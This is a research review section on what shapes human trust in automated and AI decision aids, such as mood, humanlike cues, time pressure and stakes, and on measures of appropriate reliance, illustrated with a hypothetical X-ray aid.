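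## What shifts people between analysis, analogy and feeling

A doctor who checked the X-ray aid's record on adults' and children's films separately would avoid the errors of relying on its average. But separate checks take time, knowledge and motivation. Without these, she may judge the aid by its category or by how she feels about it.

### Mood and liking

In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) tested whether a mood unrelated to an automated aid affects trust in the aid. Participants watched video clips that put them in a good or bad mood, then did an X-ray screening task with a fictitious automated system. Merritt measured their attitudes and reliance at five points.

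Happiness increased both trust in the system and liking for it throughout the task. Early on, only liking significantly predicted reliance. Later, trust predicted it. People's estimates of the machine's accuracy, and of their own, had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point.

The early result makes sense, since people who have barely used an aid have little to analyse. The finding about accuracy is easier to misread, because believing that the machine is accurate may lead someone both to trust it more and to rely on it. That reliance would then appear in the statistical model as an effect of trust.

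In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people doing an X-ray task simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both. Among those who took advice, liking again mattered early, and people who liked the aid better than the person shifted towards the aid during the first half of the task. This time, though, trust did not replace it in the second half, when neither liking nor trust was significantly related to whose advice people followed.

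The evidence for an effect of mood itself is less consistent. *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* also induced emotions successfully, but found no significant relationship between them and either trust or reliance. People's lasting tendency to trust strongly predicted their initial trust in the aid.

People may not notice such influences. In 2013, Merritt and colleagues concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust an automated system as much as they do, and recommended measuring implicit attitudes (automatic good or bad associations) as well as asking people directly. The Implicit Association Test, a common tool, infers these associations from how quickly people sort words or pictures. *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?* describes an experiment in which this test revealed reservations about trusting a robot over a human, while participants' answers to trust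 questionnaires depended on how reliably the robot had behaved.

Merritt and colleagues also suggested that changing implicit attitudes might help to calibrate trust. But a warmer association with the X-ray aid would presumably raise a doctor's trust in it on children's films as well as on adults', when more trust is warranted only on adults' films.

### Humanlike cues and flattery

A company can give its decision aid a face, a name and a friendly tone. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot came in eight versions, which combined a human photograph or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code, and a humanlike or machine-like writing style. Participants rated how humanlike the chatbot seemed and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. They also rated their cognitive trust,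 meaning belief in its competence and credibility, and their affective trust, meaning confidence based on its apparent warmth and goodwill.

On a seven-point scale, the humanlike style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.29 points and the photograph raised them by 0.20, while the name made no difference to them. None of these cues significantly changed either kind of trust.

People who found the chatbot more humanlike did trust it more. Ratings of humanlikeness correlated at 0.59 with affective trust and 0.39 with cognitive trust. Among people who rated their own financial knowledge as high, each extra point of humanlikeness was directly associated with 0.16 points more perceived risk, and indirectly, through cognitive trust, with 0.06 points less. Among those who rated their knowledge as low, the direct increase was 0.04 points, which was not significant, and the reduction through cognitive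 trust was 0.09. If these associations are causal, humanlikeness makes advice seem slightly riskier to people who think they understand finance and slightly safer to people who think they know little about it.

These figures are weak evidence that humanlike cues cause trust, because they come from correlations and not from the random assignment of cues. Someone who already likes chatbots may both trust this one and find it humanlike. In the main regression, knowledge did not significantly change the direct effect. Reani and colleagues state in their abstract that affective trust also lowered perceived risk, but their regressions show either a small increase or no significant relationship.

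There is less evidence on flattery. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion in the conversations they studied, but they did not assign it at random, so advisors may have flattered people who were already starting to agree.

### Accepting an answer with little scrutiny

Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add a System 3, reasoning that an AI does outside the person's head. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the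 age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes a similar distinction, describing surrender as the AI's output replacing the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

Their experiments used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known one, people must work out the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

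People with access to the AI chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71% when the AI's answer was right and 32% when it was wrong.

The 80% figure overstates how much harm the AI did, because its wrong answers were ones people tend to give anyway. Suppose those who opened the chat would otherwise have solved 46% of the puzzles, as people working alone did. They rejected only about 20% of the AI's wrong answers, so it led them away from a right answer in at least 26 cases out of 100. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would have been wrong without it.

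The AI was right about half of the time, so copying every answer would have produced slightly better results than working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The effect on confidence is harder to defend. People with access to the AI were 77% confident on average, compared with 65% for those without it, but their accuracy averaged over both kinds of trial was only about 5 percentage points higher.

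The experiments also did not directly measure scrutiny, and surrender is defined by its absence. A participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing would look the same in the data as one who copied the answer without thinking. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) offers a rival account in which people evaluate every message, quickly and automatically, by its source and by how well it fits what they already know. In this view, people go wrong because they rely on signs that can mislead them, such as confidence. Confidence is a useful sign in a person, because someone who often sounds confident and turns out to be wrong loses their reputation. Language models have no reputation at stake, and they can still sound trustworthy because developers train them towards what readers prefer.

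Shaw and Nave's results fit this account reasonably well. People rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so at least some of them were checking. An experiment that kept the answers the same but made the wording clumsy would help decide between the accounts. People should reject more of the clumsy answers if they are checking for fluency, but accept them as often as before if they have stopped evaluating.

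### Time pressure and workload

If analysis takes time, a deadline should push people towards quicker ways of deciding. Shaw and Nave expected a deadline to increase reliance on the AI. In their second experiment, 485 people could use ChatGPT on all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle.

The deadline did not have this effect. People with a time limit opened the chat on 50% of the puzzles, and people without one on 54%. The two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72% and 75%), but those with a time limit followed its right answers less often (67% compared with 80%). Typing a question and reading the reply also takes time, so the AI was not an obvious shortcut. Time pressure probably moves people towards whatever is quickest, which in this experiment may have been guessing.

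A heavy workload may have a similar effect, but these experiments did not vary it. Liao and Sundar list people who work under cognitive constraints among those most vulnerable to trusting AI too much. The effect should depend on how an aid delivers its advice. A doctor with a full waiting room might ignore an aid that takes several clicks to open, but accept labels that appear automatically on every film.

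### Stakes and feedback

People should also think harder when a wrong answer has consequences for them. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92%, compared with 88%). If feedback had only lowered their trust, they would have rejected more answers of both kinds, so they were probably checking more.

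The table brings together how many puzzles people solved in the three experiments, with the AI's right and wrong answers combined.

| Group | Without AI | With AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 46% | 51% |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 47% | 52% |
| Experiment 2, 30-second limit | 33% | 39% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 42% | 50% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 64% | 63% |

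An AI that was wrong half of the time seems to have helped people a little when they were doing badly on their own. It stopped helping once they had reason to try harder and could do better than the AI by themselves. Even then, they followed 58% of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave take this as a sign of surrender, because people who deferred to the AI only because they thought it was accurate should have stopped when they saw it fail. But each person had only six puzzles with the AI available, so they had little chance to learn how unreliable it was.

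The same group received both payment and feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) changed the stakes without adding feedback to the incentive. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

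| Group | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no stakes | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| No AI, stakes | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, no stakes | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| AI available, stakes | 2% | 17% | 74 |

Stakes led people to ask the AI slightly less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and made them somewhat more accurate. The stakes did not significantly change how often people declined to answer. In a later experiment, participants got a reminder of the stakes before every question. Stakes then raised the share who declined from 32% to 41% without AI, but only from 2% to 8% with it. The pattern was much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

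Delegating to the assistant could have been sensible, because participants did not know that its advice was usually wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the wrong advice rules this out. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Someone who judged the assistant by what chatbots can usually do therefore had good reason to expect a right answer. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so anyone who thought they had more than a 50% chance of being right could expect to gain by answering.

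Stakes may have had a weaker effect here than on the puzzles because there was less to analyse. A person can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle by thinking harder, but that won't help them recall the colour of a uniform they never noticed. The lack of feedback may also have weakened the effect, but the two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

### Expertise and the disposition to enjoy thinking

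Enjoying effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, partly protected people from the AI's wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition opened the chat less often and solved more of the puzzles on which the AI was wrong. Once they opened it, however, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers.

This suggests that a high need for cognition did more to keep people from asking for advice than to make them check it. If so, it would do little to protect a doctor from an aid that labels every film automatically. Jones and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because their participants received advice without asking for it, and those with a high need for cognition resisted persuasion best.

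Two other traits had larger effects in the first puzzle experiment: trust in AI and fluid intelligence, which was measured with a two-minute reasoning test. By the statistical model's estimates, if someone would follow 80% of the AI's wrong answers, a person one standard deviation higher in trust in AI would follow about 93%, and a person one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence would follow about 48%. In the second experiment, trust in AI again predicted following the AI's answers, but fluid intelligence did not, perhaps because that analysis combined right and wrong answers.

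Knowledge of the subject gives a person more to analyse with. In Reani and colleagues' investment study, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to trust it more, but this link was weaker among those who rated their own knowledge highly. Overall, these people reported somewhat more affective trust than others (a correlation of 0.33) and very slightly more cognitive trust (0.11). Self-rated knowledge may measure confidence as much as expertise. Even real experts can use advice badly. The professional forecasters in Logg and colleagues' research made worse forecasts because they discounted an algorithm's advice.

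Relying on an aid may also reduce the expertise needed to judge it. Shaw and Nave cite studies of AI-assisted endoscopy in which repeated deference to the AI could weaken doctors' unaided performance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and how much they learned from them. It interprets this as cognitive surrender on a large scale, because calculators and search engines did not cause a similar decline. The comparison with calculators gives this interpretation some support, since a student using one still has to work out which calculation to do. But a student who deliberately handed over a whole problem to save time would also learn less, so lost learning does not show how carefully students checked the AI's answers.

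### When advice becomes evidence

People who follow an aid may still be examining the case themselves. Loft and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Automated decision aids* using the speed of people's decisions. Participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task, either unaided or with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time.

People were more accurate with right advice than without the aid, and less accurate with wrong advice. When people gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than they did without the aid. The 75% aid affected choices and response times less, and people trusted it less.

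Loft and colleagues then fitted an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for each answer builds up over time and the person gives the answer whose evidence reaches a threshold first. For example, suppose the threshold is 100 units and two aircraft are in conflict. If the display provides 40 units of evidence a second for "conflict" and 20 for "no conflict", an unaided person answers "conflict" after 2.5 seconds.

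Now suppose the aid wrongly advises "no conflict". If the person treats it as an adviser, the advice might slow the evidence for "conflict" to 25 units a second. The person still gets the right answer, but takes 4 seconds. If the person treats the advice as direct evidence, it might add 30 units a second to "no conflict", which then wins after 2 seconds. With a blank display, the adviser's influence would produce no answer at all, while direct evidence would produce one in just over 3 seconds. (The real model also includes random variation, which this example leaves out.)

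In the fitted model, people mainly treated the 75% accurate aid as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the 95% accurate aid. People who trusted the aid more also drew more evidence directly from its advice. This is a sensible way to use an aid that is nearly always right, but it makes the 5% of cases where the aid is wrong harder to catch, because people can reach an answer with less information from the display.

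The model describes how people use advice once they trust its source to some degree, but it can't show where that trust came from. A doctor might treat an X-ray aid's labels as direct evidence because she has counted its errors, because a regulator approved it, or because she likes it.

### Testing the three-process account

Analogy and quick analysis are especially hard to tell apart. Suppose a doctor hears that a regulator has approved an aid and immediately expects it to be right on 88% of films. She may have used analogy, applying a rule that approved devices are good, or analysis, reasoning quickly from what she knows about the regulator's tests.

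Changing the evidence behind the approval would help to distinguish reasoning from applying a rule. A doctor who is reasoning should be less sure of an approval based on 50 films than of one based on 5,000, whereas a doctor applying a rule should be equally sure of both. A distracting task, such as remembering a long number, should also interfere with reasoning more than with applying the rule.

Dual-process theorists have a similar problem distinguishing System 1 from System 2. Aliya Dewey suggests that they could tell them apart by how analysis begins. She proposes that analysis either starts or doesn't, and that starting it makes a fixed amount of extra mental resources available at once. Quick analysis would then still differ in kind from analogy, because only analysis would draw on those resources. Sherman and Klein (2023) argue that researchers have to test how far a process has the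 features of either system. This applies to trust too, because analogy can be slow. A doctor could spend an afternoon finding out what radiologists at other hospitals think of an aid.

Experiments that changed one kind of input while the aid stayed the same offer some support for the three-process account. Merritt changed people's mood with unrelated videos, and their trust changed. Rieger and colleagues described the same support as coming from a machine or a human expert, and trust also changed. These results would be hard to explain if people formed trust only by analysing an aid's record.

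But changing one input can affect more than one process. Lee and See propose, for example, that feelings influence analysis. Suppose a doctor in a neutral mood gives the X-ray aid a trust rating of 85 out of 100 on adult films and 60 on children's. If happiness simply adds to trust, a good mood might raise these ratings to 90 and 65. If it makes her pay less attention to the aid's record, they might be 85 and 75. An experiment can separate these possibilities only if it varies both mood and accuracy. Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023) studied drivers' emotions and an in-car agent's reliability together in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*. A full test would also vary the aid's label, but none of the experiments above varied all three.

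Questionnaires that separate cognitive from affective trust measure what people believe about an aid, not how they came to believe it. In Reani and colleagues' study, the two scores had a correlation of 0.45 and different relationships with perceived risk, so they were not measuring exactly the same thing. But a doctor may work out from a company's safety record that it cares about patients, which would raise her affective trust score through analysis. She may also simply feel that an aid is competent, which would raise her cognitive trust score. If Merritt and colleagues are right that people often can't tell why they trust a system, asking more direct questions will not reveal how they formed that trust.

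*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes the role of feeling as potentially dominant. In the experiment, 70 people watched videos of self-driving cars that either drove faultlessly or made errors, such as failing to get through a construction zone. After each video, they rated their trust and 19 emotions. The car's performance predicted trust, and feelings of confidence, hostility and anxiety helped to explain the effect.

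This is weak evidence that emotion caused the trust. The researchers did not vary emotions independently of the car's driving, and participants rated their emotions and their trust at about the same time. The list of emotions also included "confident" and "secure", and feeling confident in a car is very close to trusting it.

The other evidence is mixed. Liking predicted early reliance in both of the X-ray studies, but induced emotions had no detectable effect in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, and researchers who used the Implicit Association Test with robots concluded that reliability remained a dominant influence on trust. Lee and See could reply that their claim concerns what trust is. If trust is ultimately a feeling, reliability influences it by changing how people feel, so a strong effect of reliability does not count against them. That defence is consistent, but it means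 these experiments could hardly have refuted the claim. Comparing the effects of feeling and reliability is also difficult, because researchers have no common unit for changes in mood and in accuracy, and a large enough change in either will probably outweigh a small change in the other.

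## How to measure whether reliance is appropriate

A researcher can ask a doctor how much she trusts an X-ray aid, or record what she does with its labels. Neither measure is enough to tell whether she follows the aid when she should, because that also depends on how good the aid is, how good she is without it, and what she could have known about each film.

### Trust questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the best-known questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, and it appeared in a journal in 2000. They started from words rather than a theory, asking participants to describe trust, rate how closely various words related to trust and distrust, and judge how similar pairs of words were. People usually rate the questionnaire's 12 statements from 1 to 7. Some express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and others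 distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Expert reviewers for a George Mason University database of scales point out that participants judged single words, and that the developers did not report how they turned these into statements.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted an older questionnaire about trust in computers to fit the three kinds of information in Lee and See's theory. Its statements cover how reliable the system seems (performance), how well the person understands it (process) and how much faith they have in it (purpose).

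Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared the answers of 129 students from four flight-simulation experiments. Scores on the two questionnaires were only weakly related, which suggests that the questionnaires do not measure the same thing. Jian's trust statements predicted all three of Chancey's scores to a small or medium degree, but the distrust statements predicted none of them. The choice of questionnaire can change a study's conclusion. In one experiment, people doing three tasks at once reported more trust on Jian's questionnaire than people doing two, but not on Chancey's. In another, a heavier workload lowered trust on Chancey's questionnaire but not on Jian's.

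Yamani and colleagues also found that trust and distrust were separate factors in Jian's questionnaire, not opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 ratings can therefore give the same score to people with different attitudes. Suppose one doctor rates the seven trust statements at 6 and the five distrust statements at 5, because she values the aid but watches it closely. Another doctor, who has hardly thought about the aid, rates them at 4 and 2, and both doctors average about 4.8.

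Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that Jian's questionnaire skews answers towards trust. But even an unbiased questionnaire of this kind could not show whether trust was well calibrated, because nobody can say whether 5.5 out of 7 is too much trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time. Scores are more useful for comparing groups or following one person over time.

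Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI system correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Most researchers who measure behaviour borrow a procedure from studies of human advice. A person answers alone, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed.

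Suppose a trainee uses a decision aid to label 100 difficult films as normal or abnormal. On her own, she labels 70 correctly, and the aid labels 80 correctly.

| Before she saw the aid's label | Films | Final answer matches the aid | Final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both were right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the aid was right | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| Only the trainee was right | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Both were wrong | 6 | 6 | 0 |
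| Total | 100 | 87 | 81 |

The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the aid, in this case 87%. It is a poor measure of the aid's influence, because she had already agreed with the aid on 62 films before seeing its labels. The switch fraction is the share of answers that she changed to match the aid. She switched on 25 of the 38 films where they disagreed, or 66%. (Researchers who divide by all 100 films would report 25%.)

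Neither figure shows whether she switched on the right films. With the same 25 switches, her final accuracy could have ranged from 67%, if she had switched on all 14 films where only she was right, to 93%, if she had switched on all 24 where only the aid was right.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this measure, called weight of advice. Its usual formula is

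weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the trainee first estimates a tumour at 20 mm, then settles on 27 mm after seeing the aid's estimate of 30 mm, the weight is 0.7 whatever the tumour's actual size. If the tumour is actually 22 mm across, moving towards the aid's estimate increased her error from 2 mm to 5 mm.

Other researchers adapt the trust game from economics, in which one player sends money to another, who decides how much to return. Everett and colleagues doubt that the game works well with a machine as the second player, because an AI system is unlikely to value money as people do.

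The answer-first procedure may change how people use the advice, since they commit to an answer before seeing it, whereas many real aids show their output at once. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues compared the two arrangements in an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested and found no clear difference in accuracy, though they tested only one task. Without a first answer, however, researchers cannot tell whether the aid changed anyone's mind.

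### Scoring the cases where person and aid disagree

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the first answer to calculate two scores:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched to the aid's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the aid was right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept their own right answer / cases where the person was right and the aid was wrong

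The trainee's scores are 18/24 = 0.75 and 7/14 = 0.50. Her final accuracy is 81%, compared with 80% if she had always followed the aid and 94% if she had chosen the right answer every time she and the aid disagreed.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the films on which the trainee and the aid agreed from the start, because if she then keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the aid or on herself. An older method that counts every film would give an overreliance rate of 65% (13 of the 20 films that the aid got wrong), although the trainee had already made six of those mistakes by herself. It would give an underreliance rate of 7.5% (6 of the 80 films that the aid got right). Counting only the disagreements gives 50% overreliance and 25% underreliance.

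Raees and Papangelis examined 22 papers. Ten used the older approach, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used a third scheme, in which a switch from a wrong answer to a right one counts as "beneficial over-reliance". Overreliance figures from different papers may therefore measure different things.

The two scores do not set a threshold for appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the aid together do better than either would alone. The trainee meets this standard by one film. But if an aid is right 99% of the time, a person is right 50% of the time and the aid's rare errors follow no pattern, the best policy is to always follow the aid. Someone who does so only matches the aid's accuracy, so their reliance would not count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues intend their definition for aids with systematic errors, which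 people might learn to recognise.

The paper that proposed these measures tested them on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with advice from an AI. The AI was right on half of the reviews each person saw, and some participants also saw which words had influenced its advice.

| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
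|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 30% | 72% | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Label and highlighted words | 39% | 69% | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone, so neither met the standard. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because the people who kept their right answers 72% of the time switched to wrong advice in the other 28% of cases and to right advice in 30%. They seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. With highlighted words, the two rates were 31% and 39%, which suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

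### Calibration error

These scores describe what people do with advice, whereas calibration concerns how accurate they think the aid is. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch. Engineers use it to compare an AI's stated confidence with its accuracy, and Li and Steyvers adapted it to compare the AI's accuracy with people's perception of it:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₘ/n) · |actual accuracy in group m − perceived accuracy in group m|

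Here nₘ is the number of cases in group m and n is the total number of cases. Li and Steyvers grouped cases by the AI's reported confidence, but researchers could group them by any relevant feature.

The doctor who expects the X-ray aid to match its overall accuracy of 87% on every film has an error of zero if all films form one group. If adult films (90% of films, 90% accuracy) and children's films (10% of films, 60% accuracy) form separate groups, the error is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 27 = 5.4 percentage points. The measure detects poor functional specificity only if the researcher chooses groups on which the aid's accuracy differs.

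Calibration error can also penalise good decisions. Li and Steyvers measured perceived accuracy as the share of trials on which people judged the AI to be right, rather than asking them for a probability. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time at some confidence level and people have no other information. The best policy is to judge it right every time, which makes 80% of their judgements correct but gives a calibration error of 20 points. Someone who judged it right on a random 80% of trials would have no calibration error, but only 68% of their judgements would be correct. This mattered less in Li and Steyvers' experiment, because high or low confidence was nearly conclusive about whether the AI was right. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking people for percentages.

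### Sensitivity and bias

A person can be well calibrated on average and still be unable to tell which of an aid's answers are wrong. Signal detection theory measures this ability separately from a general leaning towards accepting advice. It uses two rates: the hit rate H, which is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of wrong advice that they accept. Then

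sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. On the 38 films where the trainee and the aid disagreed, H is her relative AI reliance, 0.75, and F is one minus her relative self-reliance, 0.50. Her d′ is 0.67, so she can tell right advice from wrong to some extent. Her c is −0.34, which is negative because she leans towards the aid. If she had tossed a coin to decide when to switch, her d′ would be zero.

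Li and Steyvers' participants became much better with practice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. With the standard version of the AI, they accepted 72% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones in the first ten trials, and 90% and 18% in the last ten. Those rates correspond to a rise in sensitivity (d′) from about 0.6 to 2.2.

A single combined score can hide the difference between sensitivity and bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but they did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. If an aid is usually right when it disagrees with someone, that person will score better just by following it more often. If the trainee switched 10 percentage points more often on both kinds of disagreement, she would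 on average gain 2.4 right answers and lose 1.4.

Such a shift is easier to see when a study reports both of Schemmer and colleagues' scores. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only showed which features mattered, and to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. This looks more like people leaning more on the aid than judging it better, although the two comparisons involve different groups.

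### Responses to alarms and to silence

Researchers who study warning systems also separate responses to an alarm from responses to silence. Joachim Meyer calls acting on an alarm "compliance" and doing nothing when there is no alarm "reliance". This report uses "reliance" more broadly, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second response.

An aid's alarms may deserve more or less trust than its all-clear reports. If an X-ray aid misses almost no disease but often labels healthy lungs abnormal, a doctor should usually accept "normal" and check "abnormal". Her overall rate of agreement with the aid would not show whether she does this.

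*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance as the share of the aid's "target present" messages after which screeners rejected the bag, and reliance on silence as the share of "target absent" messages after which they passed it. Both shares include bags that the screeners would have judged the same way without the aid. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* accounts for this by first measuring each person's unaided cut-off, the amount of suspicion they need before they act. It then measures compliance as how far an alarm lowers the cut-off, and reliance on silence as how far an all-clear raises it.

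How often people follow an aid's advice to act can change separately from how often they follow its advice not to act. In *Knowing When to Pass*, participants decided whether to bet on basketball games with advice from an AI. A more reliable AI made them more accurate and more willing to follow its advice not to bet, but had no effect on how often they followed its advice to bet.

### Following the aid too often, or on the wrong cases

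Measures based on outcomes can support opposite conclusions. Suppose another trainee has the same first answers but switches to the aid's answer on 20 of the 24 films where only the aid was right, and keeps her own on just 3 of the 14 where only she was right. Her final accuracy is 79%, lower than if she had always followed the aid, which suggests she relied on it too little. But 11 of her 15 mistakes on films where they disagreed came from following the aid, which suggests she relied on it too much.

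Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, resolve this contradiction by separating how often a person follows the aid from how well they choose when to follow it. Their method compares the person's score, B, with three others:

- the baseline R₀, from always following whichever of the person or the aid is better overall
- the benchmark R, from the best possible choice in each case, given the available information
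- the constrained benchmark Rᵐ, from the best possible choices by someone who follows the aid exactly as often as this person does

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

For the first trainee, R₀ is 80. If the available information always shows who is right, R is 94. She followed the aid on 25 disagreements when the ideal number was 24, so Rᵐ is 93. Her reliance loss is 1/14, or 7%, and her discrimination loss is 12/14, or 86%. Trusting the aid a little less would gain her at most one film, whereas learning which labels to doubt could gain her 12.

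Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school test questions. The original paper had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely too much on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

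Guo and colleagues also measure losses in points, not in the number of wrong choices, so that a mistake counts for little when the person and the aid are almost equally likely to be right.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark, though. Suppose the trainee can't always tell who is right, but can see that 18 of the 38 disagreements involve haze in both lungs. The aid is right on 6 of those and on 18 of the other 20. Her best policy is to trust herself on the hazy films and the aid on the rest, which gives 86 right answers instead of 94. Her reliance loss is now 28% and her discrimination loss 56%, even though her decisions haven't changed.

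Real cases rarely fall into such neat groups, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark. For the upper limit, they treat every outcome in the data as predictable, which means bad luck is counted as poor discrimination. For the lower limit, they group similar cases and check the result on data left out of the grouping. They base their main findings on the upper limit and report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

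### Whether to judge reliance by its outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two ways to judge a decision to follow an aid. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the aid turns out to be right. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the aid was more likely than the person to be right, regardless of the outcome. Schemmer and colleagues' two scores are outcome-graded.

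Fok and Weld object that grading by outcome blames people for bad luck. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the aid in one of the rare cases where it is wrong, grading by outcome labels that reliance "inappropriate". They also describe two identical loan applications that receive the same recommendation. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, following the aid counts as right in one case and wrong in the other.

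Grading by strategy avoids this, but someone has to decide whose knowledge counts. Suppose the doctor in the earlier example follows the X-ray aid on all 100 adult films with haze in both lungs. The aid was right on only 50 of them, and she would get 80 right on her own.

| Standard | Films on which following the aid was appropriate |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 50 |
| Expected accuracy, from the aid's overall record on adults | 100 |
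| Expected accuracy, from its record on films with haze in both lungs | 0 |

If nobody had told her that the aid does badly on such films, and she had no results to learn it from, the last standard penalizes her for not knowing something she had no way to know. But grading her by her own beliefs would be too lenient, because a doctor who assumed without evidence that a good aid was useless would get a perfect score for ignoring it.

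It is probably fairest to judge the doctor by the evidence she had or could reasonably have obtained. The hospital also needs the stricter standard, because the difference between the two standards shows the value of better information.

Outcome grades are still useful in experiments. If two groups see the same cases, bad luck should affect both about equally, so a difference in their scores can show which group used the aid better. As Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge, a perfect score is not a fair target, because nobody can detect random errors.

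Fok and Weld would rather researchers graded reliance by people's strategy, or dropped the term "appropriate reliance" and measured overall performance. Their own example shows a difficulty with measuring overall performance. Avery can classify 80% of a set of images correctly alone, and Blake 50%. Both use an aid that is right only 10% of the time but explains its answers so clearly that Avery and Blake always know when to accept them. With the aid, Avery gets 82% right and Blake 55%. They use the aid equally well, and most of the difference between their scores comes from their skill at classifying images.

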